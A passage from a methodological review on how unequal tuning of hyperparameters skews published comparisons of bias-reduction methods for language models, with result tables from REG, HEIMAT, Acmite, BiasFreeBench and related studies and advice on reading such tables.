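- Set a separate logarithmic range for each method, and extend it until one end is clearly too weak and the other clearly too strong.
- Give every method, including the baselines, the same number of trials, and report computing time as well.
- Write down the selection rule, the bias measures and the stopping rule before the sweep.
- Select on validation data and report on test data, with cross-validation for small categories.
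- Retrain λ = 0, the chosen coefficient and its neighbours with at least five new seeds.
- Judge the result with at least one bias measure that played no part in training or selection.
- Publish every run, with the value of the penalty, the bias scores and the performance scores.
- If a target or an adaptive weight replaces λ, report how the target, step size and other constants were chosen.

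## What do published comparisons between debiasing methods really show?

Most published comparisons show how each debiasing method did at a single setting, often one that nobody tuned for the model being tested. Such results can show that a method works, but they are seldom enough to rank methods. Qian and colleagues compared REG with their own gender-equalising loss more carefully than most, but their results still don't show how well REG does at its best.

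### REG against the gender-equalising loss

Qian and colleagues tuned REG's coefficient because REG is reportedly sensitive to it, but they published only one row of results for REG and six for their own loss, one for each value of λ. The table places the REG row alongside rows for data augmentation (adding a copy of the corpus with the gendered words swapped), their loss at λ = 1, and their loss combined with augmentation.

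| Measure | No debiasing | REG | Augmentation | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 0.5, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence bias | 0.531 | 0.381 | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.205 |
| Conditional co-occurrence bias | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.149 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Gendered word after an occupation | 1.447 | 1.861 | 0.703 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Occupation after a gendered word | 97.8 | 108.7 | 56.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
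| Embedding bias | 0.528 | 0.373 | 0.268 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Perplexity | 117.8 | 114.4 | 118.0 | 121.0 | 118.0 |

Qian and colleagues say that the REG row comes from the best coefficient, but they give neither the coefficient nor the measure they used to choose it. The missing measure matters more. The REG row is worse than no debiasing on conditional co-occurrence bias and on both occupation tests. If they chose the coefficient by one of these three measures, REG must have been worse than no debiasing on that measure at every coefficient they tried. If they chose it by raw co-occurrence bias, embedding bias or perplexity, where the row beats the undebiased model, another coefficient could have done much better on the remaining tests. REG has the lowest perplexity in the paper, which is consistent with a choice by perplexity but doesn't prove it.

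On every bias measure except raw co-occurrence, the gender-equalising loss beats the reported REG result at all six values of λ, so a lucky choice of λ cannot explain its lead. A better REG coefficient might narrow that lead. Bordia and Bowman's best REG result on news articles lowered fixed-window μ, a close relative of conditional co-occurrence bias, by a third. The same reduction here would bring REG's conditional co-occurrence bias to 0.189, which is better than the gender-equalising loss at λ = 0.01 and 0.1 but worse than at 0.5 and above. For gendered words after an occupation, REG would have to remove 92 per cent of the bias to match the loss at λ = 0.01. The loss at its best therefore probably beats REG at its best on these measures, at least in this model. The paper's conclusion that REG is "not very effective" is less secure because it rests on a single coefficient.

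The result may not carry over to the much larger network for which Bordia and Bowman designed REG. Qian and colleagues also started from GloVe, pretrained word embeddings that already contain gender associations from other text. Because REG acts on the input embeddings, starting from GloVe could affect REG more than it would affect a penalty on the output.

The choice of word list favours the gender-equalising loss. Qian and colleagues used the same 223 gendered pairs to train with their loss and to test every model, but they used a different dictionary to swap words for augmentation. If that dictionary lacked some of the 223 pairs, augmentation left those words unbalanced in the training text, and the tests still counted them. This mismatch may explain some of the occupation bias that remains after augmentation.

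On generated text, augmentation had slightly less bias than the gender-equalising loss at λ = 1, and lower perplexity, though the differences in bias are small enough to be chance. Augmentation has no coefficient and appears as a single run, whereas the loss result was selected from six. The loss did no better even with that advantage, so the results give no reason to prefer it to augmentation for reducing co-occurrence bias. It does clearly better on the occupation and embedding tests. Combining the two methods gives the lowest bias on every measure, but improves on augmentation alone by only 0.003 and 0.004 on the two co-occurrence measures.

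### Older methods improve when someone tunes them again

In their paper on *fairlib*, a package for comparing debiased classifiers, Shen and colleagues reran eight existing methods with systematic tuning and model selection. Four of them (ADV, DADV, FairBatch and INLP) beat their originally published results, an improvement Shen and colleagues attribute to better tuning and model selection. The other four roughly matched their original results. These came from recent papers by members of the *fairlib* team, who had probably tuned them in a similar way the first time.

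If four methods improve and four stay the same, the gaps between them must change. The *fairlib* paper does not print the old scores beside the new ones, so it doesn't show which methods changed places. In its results, though, some newer methods have little or no lead over re-tuned older ones. For example, ADADV extends DADV by also giving the discriminator the correct answer, but after tuning, DADV had a slightly lower (better) distance to the optimum on both datasets: 26.3 against 26.6 on the sentiment of tweets, and 20.4 against 21.2 on professions in biographies.

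Seven of the eight methods scored within 1.3 points of one another on the tweets. BTEO, which rebalances the training data, ranked last of those seven but first on the biographies. FairSCL did much better than the undebiased classifier on the tweets but slightly worse on the biographies. The ranking of well-tuned methods therefore depends on the task. These results are all for classifiers, and there seems to be no similar comparison of debiasing penalties in models that generate text.

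### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still test several settings for a new method but not for its competitors. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce HEIMAT in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. This method fine-tunes a model to make the same predictions whichever social group a prompt mentions. They tried 12 combinations of the number of prompts and the share of a word list used to build them, but ran the other methods at their default settings.

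The table gives BERT's scores on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal. BERT scores 60.48 without debiasing.

| Prompts | Quarter of the words | Half of the words | All the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61.21 | 60.47 | 57.63 |
| 10,000 | 59.81 | 59.15 | 57.03 |
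| 15,000 | 59.92 | 57.63 | 54.25 |
| 20,000 | 55.35 | 54.97 | 51.86 |

HEIMAT's headline score, 51.86, is the best of its 12 settings. Luck probably explains little of that result, because using more prompts and more words nearly always helps. The average score across the settings is 57.4, an improvement about a third as large as the headline one, and the weakest setting is slightly worse than no debiasing. On the gender pairs alone, HEIMAT scored 50.00 and its closest competitor 50.31. HEIMAT's overall score varies by more than nine points depending on its settings, so a gap of 0.31 against untuned methods is very weak evidence about which is better.

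In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) debias language models by fine-tuning a small add-on with a loss that contains two penalties. One grows when mentioning a stereotype changes the model's predictions, and the other grows when a stereotype and a fair version of the same idea lead to different predictions. They set the weights of these penalties for each of three models. They compare the result with five other methods on the same test questions and metrics, which ensures that all the methods are measured the same way but doesn't ensure that they are tuned equally.

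Two of the competing methods seem to have been run with poor settings. Llama-3.1-8B has the same CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores with and without DSO, a method that steers a model's internal activations. DSO has an adjustable strength, so this result is weak evidence of what it can do at other settings. GenderAlign, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, cut Llama's accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, from 75.0 to 35.2 per cent when the context was ambiguous and from 81.2 to 39.3 per cent when the context gave the answer. On Qwen3-4B the losses were only 6.9 and 1.5 points. GenderAlign may suit Llama badly, or a gentler setting may have avoided the large losses.

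Acmite is sensitive to its settings too. It debiases only when the input resembles a known stereotype closely enough, and Lan, Cheng and colleagues set this threshold at 0.60 for every model and benchmark. At that threshold, Phi-4-mini scores 55.63 on CrowS-Pairs, against 59.06 without debiasing. At 0.55 it scores 58.13, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement disappears.

Even researchers with no method of their own to promote often fix the settings. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods on ten models, targeting four kinds of bias in turn. One method, logit steering, subtracts the part of a hidden state that lies along a bias direction, and a coefficient α sets how much to subtract. They always used α = 1.0, which removes the whole component, and steered only at the second-to-last layer. Stereotype scores fell in only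 35 per cent of runs, and the researchers concluded that the intervention is "often too weak". Because they tested only one strength and one layer, the results can't show whether the method is weak or the layer was a poor choice. An intervention with no effect beyond random variation would lower the score in about half of the runs, so weakness alone doesn't explain 35 per cent well.

BiasEdit, which changes a model's weights, was the most successful method in that study and lowered the stereotype score in 72.5 per cent of runs. In the Acmite comparison, it had the lowest combined score for fairness and language ability on all three models, because it cut their language scores from about 93 to between 69 and 75. The two studies used different models, data and criteria, and Chand and colleagues edited the same layer in every model for consistency. Because of such differences, a method's ranking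 in one paper does not reliably predict its ranking in another.

Some papers document the tuning of their own methods well. *COFT* (2026), on a method that adjusts a model's predictions as it generates text, measures bias and usefulness on validation data at a range of strengths. It then finds the knee of the trade-off curve, beyond which reducing bias further sacrifices much more usefulness, and takes the smallest strength within 2 per cent of it. Other researchers could apply this rule to every method in a comparison. Feng and colleagues show their results at several strengths before using the best one in their main experiments, and Lin and colleagues print their full grids. But when a paper documents only the tuning of its own method, readers can't tell whether the competing methods were tuned as carefully.

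### A common benchmark with one setting per method

Xu, He and colleagues (2025) built *BiasFreeBench* to make comparisons more consistent. None of the seven earlier debiasing papers they reviewed both compared prompting with training and measured bias in the model's actual responses. The benchmark covers four methods of each kind on up to seven models. Its Bias-Free Score is the percentage of responses that avoid the stereotype, either by contradicting it or by declining to choose.

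The benchmark standardises the tests, but each method still runs at essentially one strength. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) share one learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The "task vector" method first trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Xu and colleagues always subtract the whole change, although multiplying it by a number below 1 would give a milder edit. They vary the size of the model, the kinds of bias in the training data and the balance between those kinds.

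The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on BBQ and its changes in accuracy on two tests of general ability, BoolQ (reading comprehension) and COPA (cause and effect).

| Method | Bias-Free Score (%) | Change on BoolQ | Change on COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | – | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt | 82.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Task vector | 82.8 | −22.6 | −34.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
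| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | −2.0 | +3.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better than training. The evidence is good for the settings they used, because prompting did better, averaged over methods, on every model they trained and on both datasets. Llama's best prompting method, which has the model rewrite the question before answering it, scored 95.5. The results are much weaker evidence about what training can achieve. The task vector matches the step-by-step reasoning prompt but badly damages the model, so half the edit might have been a better compromise. DPO reduced bias a little with almost no loss of ability, so there was room to try a stronger setting. Supervised fine-tuning changed Llama's behaviour more than its score shows, because the score counts declining to choose and contradicting the stereotype as equally good.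 Llama declined in 13 per cent of cases instead of 25 and contradicted the stereotype in 39 per cent instead of 28.

The prompts also have an advantage on BBQ because some of them name the kind of bias in the question, such as age bias, while the trained models' input doesn't include this information.

### The case for default settings

Comparing methods at their default settings is reasonable because it shows what users get if they install a method and run it without tuning, as many will. A method that needs a long search for the right coefficient is worse for that reason, and a comparison in which experts tune every method hides this drawback. Defaults also prevent researchers from adjusting a method until it does well on the test set, and they take less compute than tuning, which matters when a paper compares a dozen methods.

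But a default is chosen for a particular model and dataset, and may not suit others. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) applied GuiDebias, a fine-tuning method for English models, to two models of Maltese. They kept the original batch size of 1,024, learning rate and single pass through the data. In English BERT, the method lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 60.50 to 53.08. In BERTu, trained only on Maltese, the score rose from 55.40 to 55.46 with training data checked by native speakers, and to 57.84 with machine-translated data. In the multilingual mBERTu, the score moved away from 50 with both sets of data, while bias on SEAT, a test of sentence representations, fell by up to half.

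Galea and Borg attribute the poor results to the grammar of Maltese, which marks gender far more than English does. They may be right, but the training data changed along with the language, and they did not try other settings for this method. BERTu's SEAT score moved by at most 0.001, which would also happen if training had barely changed the model. A longer run or a higher learning rate would be a simple check. Galea and Borg tried several rates for dropout, another of their four methods, and found only small differences.

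A paper can report each method's results with both default and tuned settings, which shows what users get without tuning, what the method can achieve, and how much tuning matters. In the HEIMAT grid, for instance, the results for an average setting and the best setting differ by 5.6 points.

Comparing methods at their default settings is also fair only if the new method uses its defaults too. Researchers have usually chosen a new method's settings on the same models and benchmarks they report in the paper, while the defaults of older methods come from elsewhere. A fair test would choose the new method's settings on one model and use them unchanged on another, as Galea and Borg did with GuiDebias. The argument for using defaults hardly applies to REG, because Bordia and Bowman recommend no single coefficient and the best value differed between their corpora.

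### How to read a results table

Readers should first check how many settings the researchers tried for each row. If a new method has six rows and its competitor has one, as with REG above, readers can compare the competitor with the new method's whole range, but they can't compare the new method with the competitor's whole range. They should then check which measure the researchers used to choose each setting and which data they computed it on, because "best" means little without this information.

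The competitors' results deserve as much attention as the winner's. If a competitor scores exactly the same as the undebiased model, its setting may be too weak, and if its accuracy collapses, the setting may be too strong, so neither result shows that the method itself is bad.

Converting percentages back into counts also helps. The CrowS-Pairs scores in the Acmite comparison are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs, so Phi-4-mini's improvement from 59.06 to 55.63 is a change of 11 pairs. On StereoSet, Qwen3's improvement from 67.54 to 67.02 is a change of one example out of 191. The arrows in table headings can also mislead. Galea and Borg mark lower CrowS-Pairs scores as better, but GuiDebias moved the multilingual mBERT from 52.53 to 46.46, which is further from the unbiased score of 50.

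Some claims can be tested without a sweep of coefficients. One setting, repeated with several seeds, is enough to show that a method can reduce a particular bias in a particular model. It can also be enough to disprove a general claim, as the task vector results do by showing that a large fall in measured bias can come with serious damage. A comparison can also be valid if the tuning favoured the method that did no better, as when augmentation performed about as well as the best of six gender-equalising models.

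Researchers need to test each method at a range of settings before they can claim that one method is better than another, that a method is too weak, or that one family of methods beats another. Results at several settings support stronger claims. Feng and colleagues, for example, found that letting their model correct its own answers beat direct answers at every constraint strength they tested, so the finding does not depend on which of those strengths they chose.
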